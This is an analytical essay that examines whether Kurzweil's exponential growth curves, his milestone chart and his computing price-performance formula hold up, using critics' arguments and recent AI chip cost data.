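# Kurzweil's exponential growth curves and whether culture and economic incentives sustain them

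## What Kurzweil's graphs claim and the objection from culture

Ray Kurzweil, born in 1948, is an American inventor, entrepreneur and writer on the future of technology. He was the principal developer of the first software that could read printed text in any typeface, and he founded a company in that field in 1974 and later another that sold speech recognition. Since the late 1990s he has used graphs to argue that technology improves exponentially, that the rate of improvement itself rises, and that market competition will keep the process going.

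Kurzweil's graphs grew out of his efforts to time his inventions. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he writes that most inventions fail because the timing is wrong, not because the engineers can't make them work. So in the 1970s he began to model how quickly processors, memory and communications were improving, so that he could design products for the parts and markets that would exist at launch. During the 1990s he collected data on information technologies more broadly and developed the models into a theory.

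*The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) was the first of Kurzweil's main books on the law of accelerating returns. His long essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) contains the whole argument, and *The Singularity Is Near* expanded it in 2005. A sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, appeared in 2024; the technologist Lloyd Watts, in an endorsement, calls the same law its "common foundation". The singularity is a future period in which technological change becomes so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life, and unaided humans can no longer keep up. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose *The Singularity Is Far* disputes the forecast, gives Kurzweil's date as about 2045.

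### Exponential and double exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by a constant percentage each year. That percentage, its growth rate, determines its doubling time, which is about ten years at 7 percent, three years at 26 percent, and two years at 41 percent.

Double exponential growth is steeper because the growth rate itself grows exponentially, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose two technologies each start at one unit of output per dollar. One doubles its output per dollar every ten years. The other doubles it once in the first decade, twice in the second and four times in the third, which means annual growth of roughly 7 percent, then 15, then 32.

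| Year | Exponential growth | Double exponential growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 4 | 8 |
| 30 | 8 | 128 |

Exponential and double exponential growth are hard to tell apart on an ordinary chart because both start low and then climb steeply. They look different on a logarithmic chart, where the vertical axis gives equal space to equal multiples, so the distance from 1 to 2 is the same as the distance from 64 to 128. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line whose slope shows the growth rate, while double exponential growth still curves upward.

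Kurzweil thinks people misjudge exponential growth because its early stages are hard to see. In the 2005 book he tells of a lake owner who watches lily pads double every few days. The owner goes on holiday when they cover less than 1 percent of the water and returns a few weeks later, after seven doublings (a factor of 128), to find the whole lake overgrown and the fish dead. He also cites the internet, which grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years during the 1980s without the public noticing. A decade later it grew at the same rate, from 20 million to 80 million nodes in two years, and everyone noticed. A short stretch of an exponential curve also looks straight, so people extend the pace of change they have just lived through. Kurzweil calls this habit the "intuitive linear" view and blames it for most bad long-range forecasts.

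This point about perception is fair, but it has no bearing on whether a given curve will continue. A straight line on a logarithmic chart shows past growth. To extend it, Kurzweil needs to explain why the growth should continue.

### The law of accelerating returns

His reason is what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution by faster means, and he holds that every evolutionary process speeds up because each stage supplies better tools for the next. The "returns" are whatever the process delivers, such as speed, power or value for money. The argument has four steps.

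Kurzweil argues that engineers use the products of one round of invention to carry out the next. His standard example, in a talk published by the online magazine Edge, is the computer. Engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper and assembled them with screwdrivers and wire. Half a century later, a designer set some high-level parameters and software worked out twelve levels of intermediate design. If better computers shorten the time it takes to design better computers, constant effort yields exponential growth, meaning growth by a constant multiple in each period.

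Kurzweil's second feedback loop is economic. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into improving it, and Kurzweil holds that this raises the growth rate itself. The computer industry consisted of a handful of projects in the 1940s. By 2005 its revenue exceeded a trillion dollars a year, and its research budgets had grown accordingly. Kurzweil attributes double exponential growth to this loop, and he gives equations for both loops in the 2001 essay.

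No single method can improve for ever. Kurzweil uses "paradigm" to mean one method of doing a job, such as computing with vacuum tubes or integrated circuits. He explains in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (2004) that each paradigm follows an S-curve, in which growth is slow, then rapid, then levels off as the method approaches its limit.

The larger curve keeps rising because new methods replace old ones. As the old paradigm matures, pressure builds for a replacement and research money moves towards one, which is usually already in use in some niche. During the 1950s engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could make them no smaller and still hold a vacuum. By about 1960 transistors already had a strong market in portable radios, and computing switched to them. Each replacement starts a new S-curve, and the long exponential is the sum of these curves, which Kurzweil calls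 a "cascade".

The usual objection to any exponential is that it will run out of something. Rabbits in Australia multiply until they have eaten the food. Kurzweil answers that a technology draws on two resources that are "relatively unbounded". One is the growing stock of tools and knowledge. The other is the variety of the surroundings, which in the case of technology he describes as human ingenuity together with constantly changing market conditions. (He does accept a physical limit on how much computation matter and energy can support, but places it beyond this century.)

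This mechanism is partly engineering and partly social. Engineers can examine in a laboratory how better tools speed up design and where a method reaches its limits. But cheaper transistors lead to larger budgets only if somebody decides to spend the money, and a successor technology moves beyond its niche only if buyers, firms and regulators let it. The law of accelerating returns is a generalisation about how people have behaved when a technology paid well, so, unlike a physical law, it depends on people continuing to behave that way.

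### Three claims that travel together

Kurzweil's thesis contains at least three claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Both friendly and hostile readers often treat it as a single claim.

The most modest claim, which hardly anyone denies, is that some technologies improve exponentially for long periods. Checking it requires a well-defined measure, such as calculations per second per dollar, and a series of data over time. In *Appendix L*, a critical discussion of Kurzweil, the historian Michael Bess grants that exponential patterns can persist for a while in isolated areas. He names Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, as an undeniable case.

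Kurzweil also makes a stronger claim, that the growth rate itself rises. His main example is computing, where he finds that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. This claim needs much better data, because a slight upward bend on a logarithmic chart can come from a few early or late points. Its scope has also varied. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil describes double exponential growth across "a wide variety of technologies", while in the summary of principles in the 2005 book he attributes it to information technologies.

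Kurzweil's boldest claim is that technology as a whole accelerates. He estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, and concludes that the twenty-first century will bring some 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000, and that a century's worth will take only 25 calendar years. Both figures can be reproduced by applying the pace reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. Ten years at double speed, ten at four times and five at eight times make exactly 100 years of progress, and ten full decades make 20,460. If the pace instead doubles smoothly, a century's worth of progress takes about 30 calendar years and the whole century brings 14,800 years of progress, which are the same order of magnitude as Kurzweil's figures. The unit is a harder problem. The computing a dollar buys can be measured, but measuring a "year of progress" requires someone to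 decide which inventions count and how much.

Bess objects to this claim by extrapolating it. He calculates that after fifteen cycles, or about 27 years, technological change equal to that of the whole twentieth century would fit into roughly eight hours, which he calls a palpable absurdity. His numbers fit a series in which each cycle takes half as long as the last, starting from about fourteen years. Kurzweil does write that twenty years' worth of progress will take fourteen years and the next twenty years' worth only seven. But if the cycles kept halving, progress would become infinitely fast at a fixed date, which never happens in exponential growth, and Kurzweil insists that growth rates stay finite even at the singularity. Bess's calculation therefore counts more against a loose way of extending Kurzweil's figures than against exponential growth. It can still be true, as Bess argues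 more broadly, that a pattern from one area of history need not hold for history at large. The general question remains open, and Sandberg (2018) calls it "controversial" whether there is any long-term trend towards faster change.

### Competition as the driving force

Kurzweil argues that competition keeps people supplying the money and accepting the new methods. In the 2001 essay, he writes that the "economic imperative" of a competitive marketplace drives technology forward and fuels the law of accelerating returns. He adds that each point on his graphs represents an intense human drama of innovation and rivalry, and he finds it remarkable that such disorder produces such smooth lines.

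He illustrates the point with his own speech-recognition firm, Kurzweil Applied Intelligence. Whenever the firm released a slightly more capable version, sales rose. The previous version would then sell for perhaps a quarter of the current one's price, and the firm could not even give away the version before that. The three main companies that survived stayed very close in quality, while others that fell behind, such as Speech Systems, went out of business. These firms had to avoid falling a generation behind, whether or not anyone there believed in exponential progress. Kurzweil extends this to the whole economy, which he sees as making millions of small advances, each with its own commercial justification and investors ready to pay for it. American venture-capital deals in high technology rose from just over $1 billion in 1995 to about $15 billion in 1999.

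Kurzweil applied the same reasoning to calls to stop developing dangerous technologies. The computer scientist Bill Joy had argued in *Wired* magazine that researchers should give up some technologies, including self-replicating nanotechnology, because they were too dangerous. Joy called this relinquishment. Kurzweil took the dangers seriously and often defended Joy against people who thought the technologies impossible. He also accepted narrow limits, such as a guideline proposed by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, against developing physical devices that could replicate in a natural environment. But he rejected broad relinquishment. He argued that it would drive the work underground, into the hands of the least responsible, and that giving up technological advancement would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies, and nations". Near the end of the essay, he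 went further about what it would take to stop the progression towards more intelligent machines: "We would have to repeal capitalism", along with every kind of economic competition.

This is a good argument against a complete halt. A firm or country that stops alone loses the market to its rivals, so each has a reason to continue whatever it thinks of the risks. But the argument doesn't show that progress will continue at the rate in the graphs. Rivals who all improve their products by 5 percent a year are competing just as much as rivals who all improve by 50 percent. The doubling time could lengthen from two years to ten while capitalism stayed intact.

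A second gap is that Kurzweil's evidence for the power of competition comes mostly from incremental improvement, while his long curves depend on radical innovation, which displaces existing methods, firms or habits. The speech-recognition story, for example, is about better versions of a product that customers already wanted. The law also needs radical innovation because each S-curve flattens and only a replacement can restart the growth. A firm that profits from the old method has an obvious interest in small advances but a much weaker interest in its own displacement.

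### The objection from culture

The objection from culture arises from these gaps and has two parts. First, a culture resists radical innovation. The public, regulators, professions, established firms or research funders may oppose or delay it, and their resistance can be rational, since new methods do ruin livelihoods and sometimes kill people. Second, the same culture rewards the wealth such innovation creates with profits, investment, prestige and imitation. The same person may oppose a laboratory's work and later invest in its products.

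Reward raises the growth rate by bringing in money and talent, while resistance lowers it by adding cost and delay. The charted curve shows only the balance between them, which may change. The objection is therefore that a growth rate observed under one balance will not carry over to another. This does not imply that growth will stagnate.

The effect of resistance on exponential growth depends on the form it takes. A technology that doubles every two years improves 32,768-fold over thirty years. If a moratorium freezes it for six of those years and it then resumes its old pace, it improves 4,096-fold, which is smaller by a factor of eight. On a logarithmic chart, the line has a flat step but the same slope on either side. If lasting friction instead stretches the doubling time to three years, the total is 1,024-fold, and the gap keeps widening for as long as the friction continues. If the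 method reaches its limit after ten years and opponents keep out its successor, growth stops at 32-fold. A lasting drag on the growth rate or a blocked successor is therefore far more serious for Kurzweil's theory than a delay, which it can absorb fairly easily.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier gave an early example of technological trends continuing without the social change predicted from them. It appears in *Postscript Re* (2000), where he set down his doubts soon after he and Kurzweil spoke one after the other at an event in Atlanta. In 1966, *Time* magazine predicted that by 2000 automation would be so advanced that no one in America would have to work for a living. Every citizen would receive a comfortable stipend by post, of $30,000 to $40,000 in 1966 dollars. Lanier says the magazine believed it was extrapolating sensibly from legitimate data, and he grants that the trends continued.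 Technology kept improving, by most interpretations exponentially, and productivity also rose exponentially, but Americans were still going to work in November 2000.

Lanier offers several possible reasons, which he calls candidates and does not try to rank:

- The public rejected key technologies that the forecasters had counted on, nuclear energy among them.
- Society became locked in to cars and freeways, which did not scale cheaply or elegantly. Lock-in means that heavy investment in an existing system keeps it in place when something better might replace it.
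- Law and habit entrenched the work ethic.
- Population grew, and the distribution of wealth became more unequal.
- Complicated technology may itself have created work, in what he calls a "planet of helpdesks".

Rejected technologies and lock-in are cases of resistance to radical innovation. Law and habit, by contrast, can leave an invention alone and still prevent the change in daily life that people expected from it. Population and inequality concern who receives the gains, and are hardly resistance. Lanier never sets out the two-part objection explicitly, and he says little here about how a culture rewards innovators. His example does show that an exponential curve can hold for decades while a forecast about society built on it fails completely. This weakens the case for the singularity, which is a forecast about society, much more than it weakens the case for a graph of computing power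 per dollar.

Lanier argues more broadly that history contains many exponential processes, all local and bounded. In his example, dinosaurs grew larger in a kind of arms race, and someone extrapolating that trend might have predicted descendants tall enough to touch the moon. Some trends are interrupted by an outside shock, some reach a limit, and others have their gains offset by another process, as when India's growing population consumed the extra food from high-yield crops. Lanier also suspected Kurzweil of choosing data points to fit his curves, but Kurzweil rejected the charge in his July 2001 reply, *One Half an Argument*.

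By 2005 Kurzweil had written a chapter of replies to critics, with separate headings for lock-in, government regulation and the slowness of social institutions. He argues that institutions have always been conservative and that regulation was extensive throughout the period his graphs cover, yet the curves still rose. This is a better answer than the remark about repealing capitalism because it addresses the speed of growth. If the data include a century of resistance, the measured growth rate already reflects its effect. But the answer assumes that resistance stays in proportion. A technology that displaces more people, or frightens them more, than its predecessors did may meet more opposition than the historical average. The graphs also mostly show technologies that succeeded, so they would omit any that resistance stopped entirely.

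General argument does not take the dispute much further. Kurzweil can answer a single failed curve by pointing to the cascade as a whole, and a curve that held would not refute the objection, which only denies that growth is guaranteed. But the histories of individual technologies can be checked, and three questions matter for each. First, did the curve hold both before and after the forecast, on a measure chosen in advance? Second, was it paid for by customers buying a better product, firms defending a market, or governments with reasons of their own? Third, did resistance delay the growth, slow it, or keep out the method that should have come next?

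## The chart of milestones from the first cells to the computer

Kurzweil's best-known evidence that technology as a whole accelerates is "Countdown to Singularity", a chart from early in his 2005 book. It starts with the origin of life and ends with the personal computer. The entries in between are complex cells, the Cambrian explosion (a burst of new animal body plans), reptiles, mammals, primates, upright walking, stone tools, speech, *Homo sapiens*, agriculture, writing and the wheel, printing, the industrial revolution, the telephone and the computer. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. The first gap, after the origin of life, is about two billion years, and the last, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web, is fourteen years.

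Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line that runs from old events separated by long gaps to recent events separated by short ones. Kurzweil reads this as a single continuous acceleration in which biological evolution leads directly into technology. *Chart Countdown to Singularity*, a page on his website, lists the research papers behind the dates, including one on carbon particles in Greenland rock more than 3.7 billion years old. Most of the dispute is about which events belong on the list, and no research paper settles that.

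### Why the points fall on a line

The line is partly a result of the chart's axes. An event that happened fifty years ago can't have a gap of more than fifty years before the next event, because the next event has already happened. So no point can lie above the diagonal where the gap equals the event's age. If a list includes at least a few events on every timescale, from billions of years ago down to tens of years ago, the points stay close beneath that diagonal.

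The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis supplied much of Kurzweil's data. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, lists 28 milestones from the big bang to the internet. The gap between each milestone and the next, divided by the age of the earlier milestone, is between about 0.35 and 0.75 every time except the last, when it is 0.9. That much variation is barely visible on axes that cover a factor of billions.

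The points form a sloping line only if the events get closer together towards the present. A list with one event every 500 years would give a horizontal row of points, since all the gaps would be equal. The chart doesn't show whether milestones really became more frequent or whether the people who made the lists included more of the recent ones.

The line also describes growth that is faster than exponential. The pace of events doubles each time the distance to the present halves. If the present is 2000, the pace doubles between 1900 and 1950, again by 1975 and again by the middle of 1987. It becomes infinite in 2000, or in whatever year the chart-maker counts back from.

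Kevin Drum, a blogger who otherwise agreed with Kurzweil about intelligent machines, noticed that the chart stopped about thirty years before its publication. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), he extended the line to the month before he wrote and found that major inventions should by then be arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied by email that it isn't valid to extend a line on a chart with two logarithmic axes. He wrote that the chart only shows that change accelerated in the past, and that a forecast needs a linear time axis. He is right, but this means the "countdown" chart can't be used to predict a date.

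The writer Kevin Kelly argues in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* that anyone who had plotted the same chart in 1800 would have found the singularity arriving in 1800. Modis's dates support this. If we count back from 1800 and drop everything later, the gaps are still between 0.35 and 0.75 of the milestones' ages, again except for the last, at 0.93.

### Who chose the milestones

Lanier asked whether Kurzweil was picking points to fit the curves he wanted, and he showed how easy that would be. A pessimist could list Sputnik, Apollo, the space shuttle and the recent bad luck of the Mars missions, and conclude that space exploration was winding down. Lanier didn't believe this forecast, but he thought the method was essentially Kurzweil's. In his other example, which is closer to the milestone chart, the American Revolution, the Civil War, women's suffrage, civil rights, the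 anti-war movement, women's liberation, gay rights and animal rights seem to come faster and faster. During his childhood in the 1960s, they seemed to point to a moral singularity in about 1969.

Kurzweil answered that adding points made his trends clearer. He asked whether Lanier really thought a calculating device from about 1901 could match the price-performance of one from 2001. This is a sound answer for computing, because every machine has a price and a speed, but it doesn't help the milestone chart, because reptiles and the printing press have no such measure in common. Surveys of technologies that nobody picked for their growth would be a broader test of whether he selected his examples to fit. In the same reply, Kurzweil narrowed his claim of exponential growth to the processing and movement of information, and he accepted that transport was at the top of an S-curve.

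Kurzweil gave a better answer in 2005. He granted that the first chart reflected his own view of the key developments, and plotted fifteen lists of milestones together, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The points scatter more than in the first chart, but they follow the same trend.

Modis had collected these lists for his own articles of 2002 and 2003. He pooled 302 milestones and grouped those with similar dates into the 28 used above. Modis acknowledges the data's weaknesses and counts only twelve of the fifteen lists as independent. The Nobel laureate Paul Boyer sent him a list without dates, so Modis added the dates himself. Another list consists of Modis's own guesses, and some of the data came from an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for his class. One of Kurzweil's fifteen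 lists is the set of 28 milestones that Modis had already distilled from the others.

The lists cover technology least thoroughly. Eight of the fifteen contain no event from the last thousand years, apart from entries that mark the present, because their compilers were writing about cosmology, fossils or human origins. Sagan's list reaches the present, but its entries for the last 4,800 years come 400 to 500 years apart, which gives the horizontal row described earlier. That spacing is weak evidence about the pace of history, because Sagan squeezed 15 billion years into one imaginary calendar year. A second in that year represents about 475 years, so he could hardly have spaced the entries more closely.

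All the compilers also looked back from roughly the same time. Modis raises this problem in an afterthought, where he plays devil's advocate against his own data. People remember recent events better than remote ones, and he thinks this alone would be enough to explain the pattern. An acquaintance told him Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet, and he wonders whether Thomas Edison would have agreed. Combining many lists averages out the quirks of each compiler, but it can't remove a bias they all share.

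The same difficulty affects the best statistical support for the chart. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* reports that a very simple function, with a singularity in about 2029, describes Kurzweil's series extremely well. A similar function fits a list that the Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled independently of Kurzweil. This is good evidence that Kurzweil did not rig his list, but Panov also chose his milestones looking back from the information age, so the agreement between the lists does not remove the difficulty.

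Some of the crowding of milestones toward the present must be real. Fifty thousand years ago, as Kurzweil notes, not much happened in technology over a thousand years, and far more has happened in the last thousand. The chart is reasonable evidence that change has sped up over very long periods. It doesn't show how much of the slope comes from our remembering recent events better, or how fast change is speeding up now.

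### The arithmetic of progress

Kurzweil's forecasts depend on his claim that the rate of progress doubles every ten years. In his email to Drum, he pointed to a chart of how quickly people adopted telephones, television and mobile phones as the source of that figure. The ten-year figure doesn't come from the milestone line, where the doubling time depends on the distance from the present.

A short formula gives the totals for smooth doubling. Measured at the pace of 2000, the T years after 2000 bring

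(10 / ln 2) × (2^(T/10) − 1) years of progress,

where 10 / ln 2 is about 14.4. Over a full century the bracket equals 1,023. For the twentieth century, the same method gives 14.4 × (1 − 1/1,024), or about 14. The last column of the table uses the rounding by whole decades described earlier.

| | Kurzweil's figure | Smooth ten-year doubling | Each decade at its closing pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in the 20th century | 25 years (2001), 20 years (2005) | 14 years | 20 years |
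| Progress in the 21st century | about 20,000 years | 14,800 years | 20,460 years |
| Calendar time for the next 100 years of progress | 25 years | 30 years | 25 years |

The closing-pace method also produces the 2005 book's figure for the twentieth century, since ten years at full pace, ten at half, ten at a quarter and so on equal 20 years at full pace. It does not produce the 25 years that Kurzweil gave in 2001.

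Changing doubling times could explain that figure. According to the 2001 essay, the rate of acceleration is itself growing, so earlier doublings took longer. If they took about eighteen years on average, the twentieth century comes to 25 years of progress. Slightly faster future doublings, of about nine and a half years, would raise the total for the twenty-first century from 14,800 to 20,000.

But the third figure doesn't fit this explanation. To fit a hundred years of progress into the first 25 calendar years, the pace would have to double about every seven and a half years from the start. If it kept doubling at that rate, the century would bring more than 120,000 years of progress, not 20,000. Kurzweil probably rounded up by decades. The discrepancy matters little, since smooth doubling every ten years also gives the twenty-first century about a thousand times as much progress as the twentieth.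 The weak points of his estimate are the ten-year doubling time and the unit of progress.

### The test of recent decades

Modis used the milestones to make a forecast whose dates have since passed. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it introduces multiplied by the time until the next one, and he assumed that all 28 were about equally important. The change at each milestone is therefore inversely proportional to the gap that follows it. He fitted two curves to these values. One was exponential, and the other was the growth rate of a logistic curve, the standard S-curve. This growth rate rises, peaks and falls. The logistic version fitted slightly better, though Modis calls this a weak argument.

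The two curves are almost the same up to 2000 and then diverge. On the logistic curve, the next milestones come in 2033, 2078 and 2146. On the exponential curve, they come in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. By 2022 they come every six days, and change becomes infinite less than a year later. In the chapter's abstract, Modis writes that the exponential pattern requires more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century. Milestones did not arrive at anything like that rate.

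This rules out a simple continuation of the milestone line, which Kurzweil had already disowned in his email to Drum. His ten-year rule requires much less, but if one milestone interval ran from 1950 to 1995, as in Modis's data, a pace that doubles every decade should still have produced about seven more milestones by 2025. In 2012, Modis saw no obvious candidate for even one. In 2026, one person might count smartphones, gene editing and artificial intelligence, while another might treat smartphones as part of the internet. Modis rightly complains that believers in the singularity neglect precise definitions, but his own milestones are also imprecise, since a single entry covers DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy, the Second World War, the Cold War and Sputnik.

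In his reply, published with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil did not address the milestone forecast. He argued that the law of accelerating returns concerns the price-performance and capacity of information technologies, so most of Modis's examples of slowing growth, such as population and nuclear power, were irrelevant to it. Modis uses several of these examples to argue that society brakes runaway growth. Kurzweil's argument is a fair defence of the law, but it means the milestone chart gives the law little support. If nuclear power is irrelevant because it isn't an information technology, so is the steam engine. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who had written about a technological singularity since the 1980s, replied separately that the singularity is the rise of superhuman intelligence through technology. For him, the critical question was how much computation and software this would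 take, which can't be determined from a list of past milestones.

Another way to test for acceleration is to compare lifetimes. In *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann (2008), a philosopher born in 1956, argues that he has seen less technological progress than his grandmother did. She lived from the 1880s to the 1960s and saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, plastics, computers, most vaccines and all antibiotics. Child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 percent in those years. From his own lifetime, Nordmann could cite mainly the growth of computing and the contraceptive pill.

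Nordmann's selection is as personal as Kurzweil's, and he compares about eighty years of his grandmother's life with only 52 of his own. One reader commented that he had started with the same impression as Nordmann but changed his mind while listing what was new since about 1957, from container shipping to magnetic resonance imaging. Still, the comparison doesn't need to be exact. Under the ten-year rule, Nordmann's 52 years should have contained roughly twenty times as much progress as his grandmother's eighty. If the difference were that large, people would hardly be arguing about which of them saw more change.

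Nordmann attributes the steep rise in charts of productivity after about 1750 to the spread of capitalism, which depends on growth and achieves it by creating markets and dividing labour more finely. He denies that this amounts to technological progress. He probably separates the two too sharply, since new machines also produced a large part of that growth. But if economic institutions caused much of the growth, the modern acceleration is less than three centuries old and depends on those institutions lasting, whereas Kurzweil treats it as a continuation of a process that began with the first cells.

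## Computing power per dollar since 1900

Kurzweil told Modis that his law concerns the price-performance and capacity of information technologies. It should therefore hold best for computing, which is also the easiest case to check. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil plots 49 famous calculators and computers across the twentieth century. He measures their price-performance, the useful output that inflation-adjusted money buys, as the number of instructions per second that $1,000 buys.

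The machines span five methods of computing, or paradigms. US census officials used electromechanical calculators in 1890. Codebreakers in the Second World War used machines with relays, which are switches moved by electromagnets. The broadcaster CBS predicted Eisenhower's election with a vacuum-tube computer, and engineers used transistor machines in the first space launches. Kurzweil dictated the essay to a personal computer built from integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only integrated circuits. Kurzweil argues that the growth began before them and can continue after them, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to be the next paradigm.

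Kurzweil plotted the 49 points on a logarithmic axis and was surprised that they curved upward instead of forming a straight line. His doubling times of three years, then two, then one come from this curve. Kurzweil (2020) gave much the same figures in essays he selected for the fifteenth anniversary of *The Singularity Is Near*.

Some of the upward bend may come from the choice of machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec drew a similar graph and noticed that the gap between good and bad computers had narrowed in the 1990s. The mailing-list post *Re: REVIEW: Kurzweil talk* (hal, 1999) quotes his explanation that stronger competition was eliminating underperforming machines faster. If the later points are near the top of what used to be a wide range, a curve through all the machines steepens even when the best ones improve no faster than before.

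### The model behind the curve

Kurzweil explains the bend with a small mathematical model. V is the computing power a dollar buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N is the amount people spend on computation. C1 and C2 are constants. The model has two assumptions:

V = C1 × W

rate of increase of W = C2 × N × V

The first makes computing power proportional to knowledge. The second makes knowledge grow at a rate proportional to all the computing in use, which is the dollars spent times the power each dollar buys. Engineers use existing computers to learn how to build better ones.

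Putting the two together gives

rate of increase of V = k × N × V, where k = C1 × C2.

The growth rate of V is therefore k × N. If spending stays constant, so does the growth rate, and

V = V₀ × e^(kNt),

where V₀ is the starting value and t is time. This is ordinary exponential growth, and a higher level of spending only makes it faster.

If spending itself grows exponentially, at a rate g from a starting level N₀, the solution is

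V = V₀ × e^((kN₀/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)).

Here the exponent contains another exponential, so this is a true double exponential. Each time spending doubles, the doubling time of V halves.

Kurzweil's essay gives a different solution, Ca × (Cb^(Cc × t))^(Cd × t), which he calls a double exponential. But raising a power to a further power multiplies the exponents, so the expression reduces to a constant times Cb^(Cc × Cd × t²). This grows faster than an exponential, but its growth rate rises by a fixed amount each year rather than by a fixed percentage, as in a double exponential. The slip doesn't affect his forecasts, because the formula he fits to the data is a proper double exponential.

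A more serious problem is that the model makes the growth rate proportional to spending. In Kurzweil's fitted formula, the growth rate rises by a factor of 3.4 per century, so spending on computing should also have risen only 3.4-fold in a century. Actual spending grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to more than a trillion dollars a year by 2005. An extra dollar must have added far less to the growth rate than the model assumes, probably because further improvements take more and more research effort.

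The result also depends heavily on the assumption that V is proportional to W. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book, Kurzweil calls this assumption conservative, because in practice innovations multiply each other's effects. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, instead assumes that they multiply, so that V = e^W. A constant number of people adding to knowledge at a steady pace then produces a regular Moore's law, without help from computers. If computers produce all the knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed, V becomes 1/(1 − t) in suitable units and reaches infinity at t = 1.

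The follow-up *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* contains some intermediate cases. If a quantity x grows at a rate equal to x, it grows exponentially. If the rate equals x raised to any power above 1, x becomes infinite at a finite date. A rate of x × (1 + log x) gives a double exponential, which never becomes infinite. A feedback loop between computers and their designers is compatible with all of these curves, so data are needed to determine which one occurs.

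### The formula and real hardware

Kurzweil's fitted formula is

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

For 2000, the exponent is 6 × 3.4 − 11 = 9.4, which gives about 2.5 billion calculations per second. The doubling times in the table come from the slope of the same formula.

| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10^−5 | 4.1 years |
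| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10^9 | 14.5 months |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 10.9 months |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10^17 | 10.5 months |

Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that computing power per dollar was doubling every year, but the formula he was describing does not reach that pace until about 2015.

Kurzweil used the same curve to predict that $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of one human brain around 2023. He estimates that a brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. The formula reaches that figure late in 2023.

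Kurzweil's own figures give the first sign that growth had fallen behind his 2001 formula. In the 2024 book, he writes that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did when *The Singularity Is Near* appeared in 2005. The 2001 formula gives about 220,000 times for 2005 to 2023. He now puts the doubling time at about sixteen months, which agrees with the 11,200-fold gain. That is longer than the one year he reported in 2001, so the growth rate has fallen.

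The 2024 book also has a new chart covering 1939 to 2023. Kurzweil describes its trend as a "roughly straight line", which means ordinary exponential growth. The vertical axis ends at a trillion computations per second per dollar, in 2023 dollars. The 2001 formula, adjusted for inflation since 2000, gives about six trillion for 2023, which is too high to fit on the chart.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, independently measures computing power per dollar by dividing the total peak performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers spent on them, in 2025 dollars. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew by about 49 percent a year (90 percent confidence interval 36 to 66 percent), doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, still gives 49 percent. Kurzweil's formula currently requires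 about 120 percent a year.

Twelve quarters is a short period, and growth within it was uneven. Performance per dollar rose by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, a new generation of chips from Nvidia, the largest AI chipmaker. A longer comparison gives the same average of 49 percent a year. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300, on sale from 2025, is about 37 times more cost-effective than its P100 of 2016. Kurzweil's formula gives a factor of about 800 for those nine years.

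Comparing levels is harder than comparing growth rates, because a "calculation" can be large or small. AI chips can work with numbers of 16 bits, 8 bits or fewer, and shorter numbers allow more operations per second. Epoch AI therefore multiplies the operations per second by the number of bits in each number. The average dollar bought 5.6 × 10^11 of these bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10^12 at the end of 2025. Dividing these figures by 16 or 8 gives the operations per second on 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. The table gives the formula's figures in 2025 dollars, assuming that Kurzweil used dollars from about the year 2000, which were worth nearly twice as much.

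| Operations per second per $1,000 (2025 dollars) | Early 2023 | End of 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 16-bit operations | 3.5 × 10^13 | 9 × 10^13 | 2.5-fold |
| AI chips, 8-bit operations | 7 × 10^13 | 1.8 × 10^14 | 2.5-fold |
| Kurzweil's formula | 6 × 10^15 | 5 × 10^16 | 8-fold |

With 8-bit operations, the chips fell short of the formula by a factor of about 90 in early 2023 and about 300 at the end of 2025. By then, the computing power Kurzweil estimates for one human brain cost about $115,000 in chips alone. Google's TPU v6e, the most cost-effective chip in Epoch AI's data, delivers about two and a half times the average computing power per dollar, which closes little of the gap.

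One of Kurzweil's assumptions could close most of the gap. He wrote that his figures from 2000 onwards assume the calculations used in neural networks, the brain-inspired programs behind modern AI. He expected these to be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional calculations, particularly on partly analog circuits. Multiplying the 8-bit figure for early 2023 by 100 gives almost exactly the formula's value.

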